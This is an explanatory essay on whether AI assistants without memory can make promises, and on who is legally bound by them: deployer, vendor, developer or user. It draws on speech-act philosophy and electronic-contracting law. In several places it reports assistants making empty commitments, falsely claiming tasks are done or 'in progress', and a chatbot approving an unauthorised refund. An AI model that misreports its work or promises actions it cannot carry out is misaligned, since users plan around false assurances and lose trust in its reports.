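# Who is bound when an AI assistant without memory makes a promise

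## What happens when an assistant says "I will"

AI assistants are programs that use a language model (software trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next) to answer people in ordinary language. Airlines and shops use them for customer support. Many people also use general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and some assistants now buy things or fill in forms for their users. Assistants' replies often contain commitments, which here means any statements that someone will do, pay or allow something, whether or not they are legally binding. Courts have long dealt with clerks and salespeople who commit their employers to things, but they have much less experience with programs that do so and that may have no access the next day to what they wrote.

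### Three exchanges and five possible obligors

Three invented cases will serve as running examples.

A passenger misses a flight because she is in hospital. Afterwards, she asks the airline's support chatbot what she can do, and it replies that it has approved a $420 refund, which will reach her card within ten days. The airline's written policy allows no refunds after departure. No employee has looked at the conversation.

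A shop owner asks a general-purpose assistant to compare twelve suppliers' prices. The assistant says it will work on this overnight and send him a report by nine tomorrow. He closes the chat window and arranges a meeting around the report.

A buyer tells her shopping agent, an assistant that can browse and pay, to find a refurbished laptop for under $500. It finds one at $460, ticks the box that accepts the seller's terms, and pays. The terms, which she has never seen, rule out returns and add a service plan at $15 a month.

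An obligor is whoever owes the performance. There are five candidates:

- the assistant itself, since "I will" seems to point to it
- the deployer, meaning the business or person that puts the assistant to use (the airline, in the refund case)
- a vendor that configured it, for example a software firm that sold the airline its chatbot and connected it to the airline's help pages
- the developer, which built the underlying model
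- the user on whose behalf the assistant spoke, such as the laptop buyer

One company can hold several of these positions. OpenAI is both developer and deployer when someone uses ChatGPT directly. The airline may never have dealt with the developer, because the vendor bought access to the model. The laptop buyer is a user, but she has also done something close to deploying, since she sent the agent to deal with a stranger.

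### What the model keeps and what the product adds

A language model does not, by itself, carry anything over from one reply to the next. In the refund case, when the passenger types her question, the chatbot's software combines it with the airline's instructions to the model and perhaps some passages from the help pages. The model computes a reply from that text and from what it learned in training. The software displays the reply, and the model does no further work. When the passenger writes again to ask which card the money will go to, the software sends all of this text again, including the model's own earlier reply, with the new question at the end. The model can answer consistently only because the promise is in the text.

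Engineers call such a system stateless because it keeps nothing from one session to the next unless the surrounding software stores it and supplies it again. A session is one continuous conversation, whose text the model can read while it lasts. OpenAI describes each request to its models as "independent and stateless", and programmers who follow Anthropic's guide *Using the Messages API* send the full conversation history every time by default. Anthropic adds that the earlier assistant messages in that history need not have come from the model, since the programmer can write them. So the model has no record of its own to check whether it made a promise that appears there.

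An assistant can lose earlier text even within a session. Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text one request can hold, and vendors may set tighter limits. According to My AskAI's *Does the AI agent use the ticket or conversation history when responding?*, the company's support bot does not use a customer's other conversations, resets its memory once a conversation runs past an hour, and may retain earlier details less accurately after six messages from the customer. A passenger who came back from lunch to ask about her $420 could find that the bot no longer had any record of it.

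A record of the promise may well exist somewhere else. OpenAI saves responses for 30 days unless the programmer turns this off, and it also offers stored conversations that have no such limit. The airline could therefore have a complete copy of the promise while its chatbot answers as though nobody had made one.

In many products, the model still computes each reply from the text it is given, but the software around it now saves material from old sessions and feeds it into new ones. The software can use saved memories (short notes about the user), retrieval (a search through past chats for relevant passages), or customer records such as bookings and support tickets.

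By late 2026 the main general-purpose assistants all have some version of this:

- ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. It does not keep every detail. OpenAI's own figures, in Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, put factual recall at 82.8% in 2026, up from 67.9% in 2025, which still leaves about one fact in six missed.
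- Claude got memory for all users, free and paid, in March 2026, according to Syracuse University. It saves notes by topic while a chat is going on, and on paid plans it can also search old chats, as Anthropic explains in *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Memory is on by default for individual accounts.
- Gemini's recall of past chats began reaching free users outside Europe in February 2026, 9to5Google (2026) reported. It is on by default in the UK as well, according to Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*.
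- Microsoft 365 Copilot was due to finish its general release of personalisation from chat history by late October 2026, on the schedule that Microsoft gave its customers.

Users can switch these features off or open a temporary chat that creates no memories. Whether an assistant will recall a promise therefore depends on the product, plan, region and settings.

Customer-service bots differ even more. Fin, a bot that companies install on their own support channels, has a memory feature in beta that is on by default. It keeps recent messages and summaries for 45 days and personal facts for 180, but only for customers the company has identified. Neither the customer nor the company's staff can view what it holds. If the airline used Fin and the passenger came back after two months, the bot would no longer have the exchange about the refund but might still have a record that she had been in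 hospital.

That mismatch is fairly typical, because these features mostly store facts about people. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a new page that sorts what Gemini has stored into background, relationships, work, interests and preferences. Anthropic lists roles, projects, working style and the people in a user's life. A promise of $420 could turn up under ongoing work or in a search of old chats, but neither company describes a running list of the assistant's promises.

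### Whether the assistant can do what it said

An assistant that remembers a promise may also still be unable to carry it out. A model does nothing between requests, so for a report to arrive at nine tomorrow, other software has to keep the job running or start a new one in time.

Sometimes the assistant has no such software. In TechRadar's *I can’t actually keep working on a long, manual task like this*, an editor describes giving ChatGPT nine photographs of printed tables, with roughly 250 entries, to turn into a spreadsheet. ChatGPT replied that its next message would contain a download link. An hour later it estimated another two to three hours. By the next day nothing had arrived, and when he pressed it, ChatGPT said it could not work in the background once a reply had ended. In the thread *ChatGPT promises to come back but never does* on OpenAI's user forum, a contributor who relies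 on the assistant because of memory problems reports sometimes noticing only weeks later that promised work had never come. These anecdotes don't show how often this happens, but they do show people arranging their time around such a promise.

Some assistants do have software that can act later. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can schedule a task to run once or repeatedly. It confirms the task in the conversation and lists it on a page called Scheduled, where the user can check it. Free accounts can have three active tasks and can schedule them only for a loose window such as "morning". Exact times require a paid plan. Mistral AI's *Schedule tasks* describes a similar feature, still in preview.

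The same sentence, "I will send it tomorrow", can refer to a scheduled task or to nothing at all. The shop owner cannot tell which from the wording, but he can check the Scheduled page. Even a scheduled task will not produce a report if he deletes the chat that evening, because ChatGPT then pauses it.

### Five kinds of utterance

"I will" is only one of the forms a commitment takes, and the legal treatment depends a good deal on the form. The airline's chatbot could have produced any of these:

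| Kind of utterance | Example | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of fact | "Your ticket was refundable." | It was not. |
| Statement of policy | "We refund passengers who were in hospital." | The airline has no such rule. |
| Offer | "Take a $500 voucher today and we will close your claim." | She accepts, and the airline refuses to issue the voucher. |
| Promise that the firm will act | "The airline will pay $420 to your card." | The money never arrives. |
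| Promise that the assistant itself will act | "I will check tomorrow and write to you." | Nobody checks and no message comes. |

Statements of fact and policy are true or false when the chatbot makes them. An offer needs an answer from the other party, and a promise can only be kept or broken later. The laptop purchase belongs with the offers because the agent accepted terms that the seller had proposed.

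Grammar is a poor guide to which kind of statement an assistant is making. "You will get a refund" might be a description of policy, a prediction or a promise. When an airline's chatbot writes "I will refund you", the chatbot has no bank account, and a passenger would naturally take "I" to mean the airline. The overnight report is a harder case because "I" doesn't as obviously stand for a firm.

One message can also contain more than one kind of statement. ChatGPT made a promise when it assured the TechRadar editor that the next message would contain a link. It had also written "Stage 1 is in progress", a statement of fact that was false when it appeared. The difference matters because broken promises and false statements can give rise to different legal claims.

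### The law in outline

A contract is an agreement that a court will enforce. In common-law countries such as England, Canada and the United States, a contract normally requires an offer, acceptance, an intention to be legally bound, terms definite enough to enforce, and consideration. Consideration means that each side gives or promises something in return, as when a buyer pays $460 and the seller hands over a laptop. Civil-law systems such as Germany's don't require consideration, but they do require matching declarations of intent, which are expressions of will meant to have legal effect. Most everyday contracts need no paper or signature, so they can be made in a chat window.

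A contract claim for the airline refund could be difficult because the passenger paid for her ticket long before the chatbot mentioned $420, and she gave nothing new for the promise. She would have to argue that the promise was part of the bargain she already had, or that she gave something up in exchange for it.

A claim for a false statement doesn't require a contract. It falls under tort, the law of civil wrongs other than breach of contract. The most relevant tort here is negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement for which the speaker must compensate a person who reasonably relied on it. The passenger would have to show that the airline owed her a duty of care, that the statement was untrue and careless, and that she reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result.

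The two claims can also be worth different amounts. Contract damages aim to put her where she would be if the airline had kept the promise, so she would get $420. Tort damages aim to put her where she would be if nobody had made the statement. If she let the deadline pass on a $300 travel-insurance claim because she believed the refund was coming, her loss from relying on the chatbot is $300. If she did nothing differently because of the message, she has no loss to claim in tort, even if the message was wrong.

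English lawyers disagree somewhat about how well rules of this kind cover AI. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers that publishes opinions on how English law applies to new technology, issued a statement on AI harms in July 2026. As Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* summarises it, existing law can resolve most disputes, a business cannot avoid responsibility simply because a chatbot produced the false information, and developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harm. A year earlier, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, was more worried. Its discussion paper, as PPC Land reported, raised the possibility that no person would be liable for some harms. That worry seems weakest for the airline, which chose to have a chatbot deal with its customers, and stronger for the laptop purchase, where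 an autonomous program did something that neither the buyer nor the developer specifically intended. The taskforce's statement is also less helpful for the laptop purchase because it focuses on tort, as Slaughter and May point out, and the buyer's problem is one of contract.

Neither document is law, although English judges have adopted earlier statements by the taskforce. Decided cases carry more weight, but how much depends on which court or tribunal decided them. A small-claims tribunal decides one dispute, usually quickly and often without lawyers, and other courts do not have to follow its decision. A first-instance court, or trial court, hears the evidence, finds the facts and applies the law to them. Its judgment binds the parties and may persuade other judges. A final court, such as the UK Supreme Court, mostly decides questions of law rather than fact, and the courts below it must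 follow its rulings. The best-known chatbot decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

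## Can the assistant itself make a promise?

A promise is a speech act, meaning something a person does by speaking or writing, such as naming a child or ordering a coffee. It creates a new obligation, which the speaker owes to the promisee, the person who received the promise. If the shop owner's human secretary tells him "I'll have the report for you by nine", he can complain if it's late or release her from the promise, but a customer who overheard her can do neither.

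The AI assistant wrote much the same sentence. Whether that created an obligation for it depends partly on what promising requires, and philosophers disagree about that.

### What promising requires

Searle (1965), in *What is a Speech Act?*, compares promising to a move in a game. Certain words count as taking on an obligation, provided that certain conditions hold. Some of them apply to all serious talk (both sides know the language, nobody is joking or acting under threat). The ones that matter most here are these:

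- The speaker describes a future act of their own.
- The hearer would like the act done, and the speaker believes this.
- It is not already obvious that the speaker will do it.
- The speaker intends to do it.
- The speaker intends the words to create an obligation to do it.

Searle calls the last of these, the intention to bind oneself, the essential condition. Dickens's Mr Pickwick did not promise to marry his landlady, even though she thought he had, because he did not intend to bind himself. The intention to keep the promise matters less. A swindler who borrows money and never means to repay it has still promised to do so. Searle therefore amends his list so that an insincere speaker only has to take responsibility for having the intention to perform.

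The airline refund example may already fail the first condition. On Searle's account, a speaker cannot promise that someone else will do something, only to see that they do it. So "the airline will pay $420" could be a promise if the speaker is the airline, but not if the speaker is the chatbot.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz treats promising as a normative power, which is an ability to change people's duties and rights by an act meant to change them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), he thinks people have this power because it is good for them to be able to shape their lives and to let others depend on them. An assistant has no obvious life to shape, but Raz allows that institutions can hold such powers too, on a somewhat different justification. David Owens locates the value of promising in the promisee's interest in having authority over what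 the promisor does, and the shop owner would certainly like that authority over his assistant.

Under T. M. Scanlon's Principle F, a person must do something if they have voluntarily and intentionally led someone to expect it, knowing that the other person wants assurance and aiming to give it. Each must also know what the other knows and intends. The duty then holds unless the promisee agrees to let them off or there is a special justification. Scanlon thinks breaking the promise is wrong because it unfairly manipulates the other person, so the shop owner would have a complaint even if he had arranged no meeting. Judith Jarvis Thomson's rival account requires an actual loss.

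Scanlon's view seems to leave more room for an assistant that can promise, since users do form expectations. But it still requires the promisor to have considerable knowledge and purpose. It also faces a known objection. If a friend has broken so many promises that nobody believes the next one, then on this view the next one seems to create no obligation, which strikes most people as wrong. Much the same problem arises when a user has learned to ignore ChatGPT's "I'll get back to you."

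### Intending to be bound

People who argue that an assistant cannot promise usually say that a promisor must intend to be bound, be able to perform, still exist when performance is due, and be answerable for a breach.

Searle supports the premise about intention most directly. According to Williams and Bayne's *Chatting with Bots* (2024), Reto Gubelmann is among the philosophers who deny that chatbots can form intentions. Ants that happen to trace a sentence in the sand assert nothing, because they don't intend to produce speech. Williams and Bayne are less sure that chatbots resemble the ants. They cite experiments in which researchers found internal states that switch a task on or off across many different texts, as an intention might. But the tasks, such as translating into Spanish or naming a capital city, are very different from taking on a duty.

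A better objection does not depend on the assistant's inner states. Liberman (2020) argues that publicly expressing a state of mind brings the commitments that go with it, whether or not the speaker is really in that state. Resolving to do something commits a person to doing it, so announcing the resolve does too. In ordinary practice, people can't get out of a promise by saying they didn't really intend anything when they made it. If Liberman is right, the passenger does not have to prove that the chatbot had any particular state of mind. But arguably the speaker must still be the kind of thing that can resolve to do something. A recorded "we will call you back" message commits the company that recorded it, but nobody thinks the answering machine has resolved to do anything.

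### Being able to perform

In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how often assistants make empty commitments, which they define as promises of a later action that nothing in the assistant's tools or surrounding software can carry out. The assistant may lack the tool ("I'll email you" with no email access), it may not be running when the time comes, or it may promise that a third party it cannot instruct will do something.

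The researchers gave models 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and similar follow-ups. Four small, freely downloadable models failed in 45.9% of replies when they had no tools and no information about their own limits. Most of those failures were empty promises, and the rest were claims that the task was already done ("Done! I've set a reminder"). OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4%, mostly because it declined and told users how to get what they wanted.

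The 45.9% is probably somewhat high. The automated checker sometimes flagged replies that human readers thought were fine, and removing all such disagreements leaves at least 31.5%. The figure also depends on the mix of requests. More than half came from templates, which produced failures about twice as often as requests taken from voice-assistant commands. Still, a shop owner using a cheap assistant has a real chance of receiving a promise that the assistant could never have kept.

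None of this shows that the assistant failed to make a promise. If a woman promises to lend her brother $1,000 on Friday but doesn't have the money, she has still made a promise, and she will break it on Friday. Searle requires a sincere promisor to believe the promised act is possible, but he doesn't require it to be possible. In *The structure of illocutionary acts* (1969), a chapter of his book *Speech Acts*, he accepts that a speech act can be defective and still take place. Ability also depends on the set-up. When Tang and colleagues gave the small models a scheduling tool, the failure rate fell to 14.8%. An argument about ability can therefore rule out particular promises by particular products, but it cannot show that assistants in general are unable to promise.

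### Lasting until performance is due

Forgetting a promise doesn't release the person who made it. A man who promises his neighbour a ladder for Saturday still owes it to her even if he forgets by Friday. So an assistant's lack of memory doesn't by itself mean that it owes nothing, although it may well make its promises unreliable.

Ceasing to exist is another matter. If the man dies on Friday, he is no longer there to lend anything. When the shop owner opens a new chat at nine and asks for his report, he might be dealing with a promisor that has forgotten, or with one that never promised him anything. Which it is depends on what made the promise in the first place, and there are several candidates:

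- **The model**, which is still there in the morning. But the same model answers a vast number of people, so it would owe every promise in every one of those conversations, including promises that conflict.
- **A single run of the model**, which produces one reply. This promisor would be gone before the shop owner had finished reading.
- **The session**, which contains the promise and everything that led up to it. It does nothing after the last reply, but he can reopen the old chat and carry on.
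- **The product**, such as "the airline's assistant". It can survive a change of model, but mainly because the same business keeps running it under the same name.

The session seems the best fit for what the shop owner was talking to. On that view, a new chat is a different promisor, even though it runs on the same model.

Software can save the note "promised supplier report by nine" and feed it into a new chat. The new session then has the note in roughly the way that a new clerk has a predecessor's file, though a philosopher who follows John Locke in tying personal identity to memory might conclude that the same promisor has returned. A promise on the assistant's side of a conversation does not establish who made it, because programmers can write that side themselves.

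The best objection is that the premise is too strong. A builder who dies halfway through a job still promised to finish it, even if nobody can now keep that promise. Something other than the promisor can also often do the work. For example, a scheduled task could deliver the supplier report while no session is open. The objection seems right about what it takes to make a promise, but it doesn't help much in explaining who is bound by the promise afterward. When the builder dies, his estate takes over his debts by law. A closed session has no estate, so unless some person or company was bound all along, nobody owes the shop owner anything at nine.

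### Answering for a breach

Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that an entity can assert something only if the people it deals with can sanction that entity. As Williams and Bayne explain the argument, this requires that people keep track of the speaker's credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Current chatbots may satisfy the first two conditions, since people judge their reliability and developers train them on human ratings. Butlin and Viebahn think they fail the third. They compare chatbots to a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough users press a "wrong" button. The thermometer responds to criticism, but criticism can't hurt it because it has no interests. Their argument is about assertion, but it seems at least as strong for promises, since much of what a promisee gains is someone to hold to account.

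Guido Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, starts instead from the words people use to describe conversations with chatbots. People can describe them only as statements, promises and requests, and these words already imply that the speaker is answerable to the hearer. Either chatbots don't really speak, and there is no vocabulary for what they do, or the notion of responsibility has to be broadened to include them, which is the option Löhr prefers.

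Chatbots do part of what a promisor does, since a user can challenge an answer and often get a correction or an apology. But they are poor at treating the promisee as the person in charge of the promise. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) found that, in a simulated workplace chat, smaller models went on keeping promises after the promisee had released them. Larger models, and models that reasoned before replying, dropped promises when anyone told them to. Developers might fix this behaviour, but Butlin and Viebahn's objection would still stand. The passenger's practical problem would also remain, because a chatbot can offer her little more than an apology from its own resources.

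### Do language models perform speech acts at all?

The premises about intention and answerability are part of a wider dispute about whether chatbots can make assertions. Williams and Bayne give three reasons for taking chatbot assertion seriously. Chatbots have the function of informing people, at least after suitable training. They also seem to switch between kinds of speech, since people worry about a false sentence in a reply to a factual question but not about the same sentence in a short story. Finally, they defend, explain and withdraw what they have written, roughly as people do.

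Against this, sceptics argue that chatbots do not understand their words, have no beliefs or intentions, cannot track what their hearers think, or are not subject to the norms that govern speech. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) argues that language models cannot track what hearers think because understanding other minds requires a grasp of cause and effect, which the models cannot acquire. Williams and Bayne also described models' reasoning about other minds as brittle, but the tests they cite are from 2023 and 2024 and are a poor guide to current models. Better models could weaken objections of this sort, but not Butlin and Viebahn's, because becoming more capable does not in itself give a system interests.

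Williams and Bayne take a middle position. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day is partway to asserting, and they call chatbots "proto-asserters" in a similar sense. This idea works fairly well for statements such as "your ticket was refundable", but it is harder to extend to promises. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, whom they quote, hold that promising does not come in degrees. Whatever one thinks of the psychology, the passenger needs a yes or no answer about whether anyone owes her $420.

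Fintan Mallory proposes another compromise, that users are playing a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character who speaks. That may describe some conversations with AI companions, but the shop owner was not pretending when he arranged his meeting.

### Speaking for someone else

On the proxy view, the assistant's words are somebody else's speech. In Philip Nickel's example, which Williams and Bayne retell, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She does the talking, but the request and the responsibility are his. Green and Michel apply the idea to a police department whose AI system issues traffic fines that the department endorses in advance.

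The view fits the airline case well, because the airline put the chatbot on its website to answer customers, and it fits the laptop purchase, where the agent acted for the buyer. It fits the overnight report less well. Williams and Bayne object that a general-purpose chatbot often has no clear principal (the person on whose behalf it speaks), and it is not obvious that OpenAI was promising a shop owner a comparison of twelve suppliers.

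Butlin and Viebahn raise a further difficulty for the view that the chatbot is the airline's proxy. Some proxies only read out a script, but no one at the airline wrote the message about the refund, and the refund was against its policy. Other proxies use their own judgment about what the principal would want to communicate. They are speakers themselves, so they need all the capacities that chatbots supposedly lack. This is a problem for the proxy view as a theory of who is speaking. It does less damage to the claim that the airline is responsible, because a business can take responsibility in advance for messages it didn't compose.

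Löhr thinks the gap in responsibility remains. He imagines a home assistant, sold by Amazon, that keeps learning from its owner. If it orders chocolate, Amazon owes the chocolate. But if it promises to buy a new product on release and doesn't, Amazon's technicians may find nothing wrong with it, and Löhr concludes that neither the company nor its engineers can answer for the broken promise. His argument depends heavily on the company lacking control. Most of today's assistants don't learn this way, because only the text given to the model changes. Tang and colleagues also show that a deployer can check before launch whether its assistant makes promises that its tools cannot carry out, so for promises of that kind at least, the deployer has a weak excuse if it says it could not have known.

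Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief or an action only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. By that standard, the shop owner had good reason to plan around nine o'clock only if someone accepted responsibility for that time, and he may not be able to tell whether anyone did. Chris Cousens points out in *Large Language Models in Large Language Games* that email now raises the same doubt, since a promise in one may or may not have a human author. Much of working life depends on online promises, so it would be hard for people to stop acting on them.

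### Why the assistant cannot owe anything in law

Even if an assistant met every condition for making a moral promise, it could not be legally bound by one, because it lacks the legal personality that human beings and companies have. Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties, own property, and sue and be sued. The passenger therefore could not sue the chatbot, which also had no property from which to pay her. *Chatbots in the dock as AI liability questions mount* (New Law Journal, 2026) notes that under English law claimants must look instead to the developers, operators or companies that deploy AI systems.

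A legislature could make assistants a new kind of legal person, and companies are already legal persons without having minds. But a company can own assets, which its creditors can claim. If the assistant were a legal person with no assets, the passenger would be worse off, because the airline could direct her claim to an assistant that couldn't pay.

Businesses have already argued that their chatbots are third parties. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany rejected this defence in a case about misleading statements by a chatbot on a medical practice's website, and held the business liable.

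## Whose act is the assistant's message?

The business in the Hamm case argued that its chatbot was a third party. This is an argument about attribution, which means treating an automated system's output as the act of a particular person or company. The airline's chatbot cannot itself owe the passenger $420, so she needs a rule that makes its message somebody's act, preferably the airline's. Such rules are older than language models, and they usually attribute the output to the business that deployed the system.

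### Attribution, liability and authentication

Attribution differs from liability, which concerns whether a person must pay or perform. The airline could accept that the refund message was its own and still deny that it owes anything, for example because the passenger gave nothing in return for the promise.

Authentication means proving who sent a message. If the passenger produces a screenshot, the airline might reply that she edited it or that it came from a fake support site. The chat log should settle that. But even if the log shows that the airline's chatbot wrote the words, the airline might argue that a program wrote them, not the company. Rules on attribution deal with that argument.

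Lawyers haven't always used "attribution" this way. The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafts model laws that countries can adopt. The attribution rules in its 1996 model law on electronic commerce are about whether a message really came from its named sender. In the guide to its newer Model Law on Automated Contracting, UNCITRAL (2025) uses "attribution" for linking an output to a person rather than to the system. It expects courts to make this link before they consider liability, since they need to know whose conduct they are judging.

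### An insurer and its computer

In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst* (1972), the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit heard a case in which an insurer blamed its computer. Bockhorst's car insurance policy had lapsed in August 1969 because he had not paid his premiums.

At about 12:45 a.m. on Saturday, October 4, Bockhorst had an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he posted a cheque for six months' premium to State Farm's local agent and told the agent about the accident. The agent collected the cheque at about 1 p.m. and sent it to the regional office, but didn't mention the accident or the time of payment. On Monday the agent told the company's claims adjuster, who told the claims superintendent, and both doubted that Bockhorst was covered.

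Another department had entered the cheque into the computer. The computer issued a notice that reinstated the policy from 12:01 a.m. on October 4, about 44 minutes before the accident. State Farm mailed the notice on October 10 and did not tell Bockhorst until November 18 that he had no cover.

State Farm argued that the reinstatement was an unavoidable result of how the computer worked, and that the company had never chosen to give up its right to refuse. The court disagreed. Judge Murrah wrote, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault," and the court upheld judgment for Bockhorst.

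The decision is narrower than that sentence. The court applied the Kansas law of waiver, under which a party gives up a right only if it does so intentionally and with full knowledge of the facts. The judges found that State Farm's staff had that knowledge, since several of them knew about the accident before the notice went out. They also attributed the wrong starting time to information the local agent had left out.

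The case therefore helps the passenger if the airline simply blames its computer. It doesn't establish that a company must honour whatever its computer produces, and nobody at the airline knew about the refund message. The judges also assumed that a computer does only what its programmers tell it. That assumption fits a 1969 billing system better than a language model.

### Electronic agents in US statutes

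The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999), from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, is a model statute for US states. Forty-nine states have adopted it, according to *From Chatbot to Checkout*, the Future of Privacy Forum's analysis of assistants that shop for their users.

Under UETA, an electronic agent is a computer program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action, or to respond to electronic records or performances, without review or action by an individual. The airline's chatbot fits this definition because it answers typed messages without an employee reviewing them. The laptop buyer's shopping agent fits too. Despite the name, the drafters considered an electronic agent a tool. They wrote in an official comment that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results, because the tool has no will of its own.

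The drafters assumed that an electronic agent could act only within its preset programming, but they allowed that AI might one day produce programs that learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions. They suggested that courts could then interpret the definition of an electronic agent to recognise these new abilities.

It is not entirely clear what they were inviting courts to do. A court might just confirm that learning systems are electronic agents too, or it might go further and decide that a system with something like a will of its own is no longer a tool. The second seems unlikely for the airline's chatbot, because nothing in the statutory definition requires preset programming and most chatbots do not rewrite themselves as they talk to customers. If the chatbot were not a tool, the refund message might also be nobody's act, because UETA's definition of a person covers individuals,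 companies and other legal entities but not programs.

Under Section 9, an electronic record, such as a chat message, is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, which anyone can prove in any manner. This is close to circular on its own, but under the official comment, a person's acts include those of their electronic agents. Nobody can therefore ascribe a message to a machine instead of "the person operating or programing the machine". In one of the drafters' examples, a computer sends out a purchase order when it receives certain information about stock. The order is the act of the computer's owner, just as it would be if an employee had typed it.

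Unlike the purchase order, the refund message went against what the airline wanted, but that probably makes no difference to attribution. The drafters left an electronic agent's own errors mainly to the general law of mistake, which would make little sense if those errors were not the user's acts.

Section 9 also bears on the assistant's lack of memory, because it makes the effect of a message depend on the circumstances when the message was created. If the chatbot cannot access the exchange the next morning, the passenger may find it harder to prove what it wrote, but the message is still the airline's.

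Under Section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or what terms resulted. This rule applies to the shopping agent that bought the laptop at an automated checkout. A human can also form a contract with an electronic agent, so a passenger who typed "I accept" in reply to a chatbot's offer of a $500 voucher might have a contract with the airline. Massachusetts adopted these rules almost word for word, as the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* shows, and so did California, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*.

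The airline might object that no human intended to make that offer. The drafters answer that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. This is a much weaker requirement than Searle's, which is that a promisor must intend the words to create an obligation. On the drafters' approach, it seems enough that the airline meant to run a chatbot that makes offers to passengers.

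The Future of Privacy Forum concludes from section 14 that shopping agents can probably commit their users to purchases. But the section leaves the contract's terms to ordinary contract law, so it does not settle whether the laptop buyer owes $15 a month for the service plan.

Congress passed a related federal law in 2000, the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act, or E-SIGN. It is in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* (2011) and applies to transactions that affect interstate or foreign commerce. Under E-SIGN, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

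The E-SIGN provision does not explain when an action is attributable. A seller trying to enforce the laptop contract could use E-SIGN to answer the objection that software made the purchase, but would still have to show that the purchase was the buyer's act. To show that, the seller would normally rely on section 9 of UETA as enacted in the buyer's state.

### The UNCITRAL Model Law

UNCITRAL adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It covers computer systems that can act without a human having to review or intervene, including systems whose exact output nobody can predict. UNCITRAL's earlier rules assumed that a business programmed or operated its own system, or had someone do so on its behalf. The Model Law is also meant for businesses that, like the airline, use a third party's system and have little control over how it works.

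Article 5 has much the same effect as section 14 of UETA. A court may not treat a contract as invalid solely because no human reviewed the steps that formed it. The same rule applies to a single action, such as making an offer or rejecting an insurance claim.

Article 7 sets the rule for attributing an automated system's actions. If the parties to a contract have agreed on a procedure for attribution, that procedure applies. For example, an airline and a travel agency might trade through an online marketplace whose rules treat any message from an airline's account as that airline's act. A passenger in a support chat will rarely have agreed to such a procedure. Without one, the law attributes the action to the person who uses the system for that purpose.

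That person does not have to know what the system did. They cannot avoid attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected, although they may have relief under the law of mistake or the Model Law's optional article 8. The refund message is therefore the airline's act, even though it contradicted the airline's policy.

Article 10 would help the passenger if the chatbot had made the opposite error, telling her that she would get nothing when consumer law entitled her to a refund because she was in hospital. Unless another law allowed it, the airline could not excuse itself solely on the ground that an automated system had handled her request. UNCITRAL intends the article to cover broken contracts as well, so a business that fails to pay what a binding contract requires cannot use automation as an excuse either.

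The Model Law applies only to forming and performing contracts. It probably doesn't cover a message from a museum's chatbot that gives the wrong opening hours to someone who has not bought a ticket, though UNCITRAL hopes the law's principles will also guide courts and legislators in other areas.

A model law has no force until a legislature enacts it. The UN General Assembly recommended this one to all states in December 2024, but it is unclear whether any state had enacted it by late 2026. In the 2026 commentary *From Code to Consent*, Kern had no case studies of national adoption to draw on and expected it to take some time. In May 2026, UNCITRAL (2026) circulated an outline of a single text that would combine the Model Law with its older texts. UNCITRAL (2026) also publishes a table of enactments, updated on September 1, where readers can check the position in a particular country.

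Around 90 countries have enacted the 1996 model law in whole or in part. Its attribution rule covers messages from a system that the sender, or someone acting for the sender, programmed to run automatically. That fits the airline's case fairly well, because the vendor set up the chatbot for the airline.

Germany has no statute on the question. Kern reports that most German writers treat AI as its user's tool, so the AI's statement commits the user if it appears to the other side to be the user's declaration of intent. The United Arab Emirates passed a law on trading through modern technology in 2023. Kern reads it as granting such technology a form of legal capacity while still making the business owner responsible for what the technology does. Companies can also write the Model Law into their contracts without waiting for a legislature to adopt it, as Kern recommends.

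### Airline, vendor or developer

"The person who uses the system" is a clear enough description when a shop runs its own software. It is less clear when three companies have had a hand in a chatbot. UNCITRAL tells courts to look for the person with the strongest link to the action, judged objectively and in light of all the circumstances. It lists five factors that may be relevant, which apply to the refund message roughly as follows:

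| Factor | Airline | Chatbot vendor | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who deployed the system | Put the chatbot on its website to answer passengers | Set it up for the airline | Supplied a general model to many businesses |
| Control over the system's settings and the action | Decided what the chatbot should handle | May have written its instructions and connected the help pages | Trained the model but had no part in this exchange |
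| Benefit from the action | Deals with a complaint without using staff | Earns a fee from the airline | Earns a fee for use of the model |
| Nature and purpose of the contract | Sold the ticket and would pay any refund | Has no contract with the passenger | Has no contract with the passenger |
| Trade usages and past dealings | Normally answers passengers' refund requests | Normally stays in the background | Normally stays in the background |

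The factors have no fixed weights, and a court could consider others. For the refund message, the airline's purpose is probably decisive, because it was using the chatbot to deal with passengers about their tickets. The vendor was supplying a service to the airline, and the developer was selling access to a model. Both companies benefited in a sense, but they would have earned much the same from a conversation about lost luggage.

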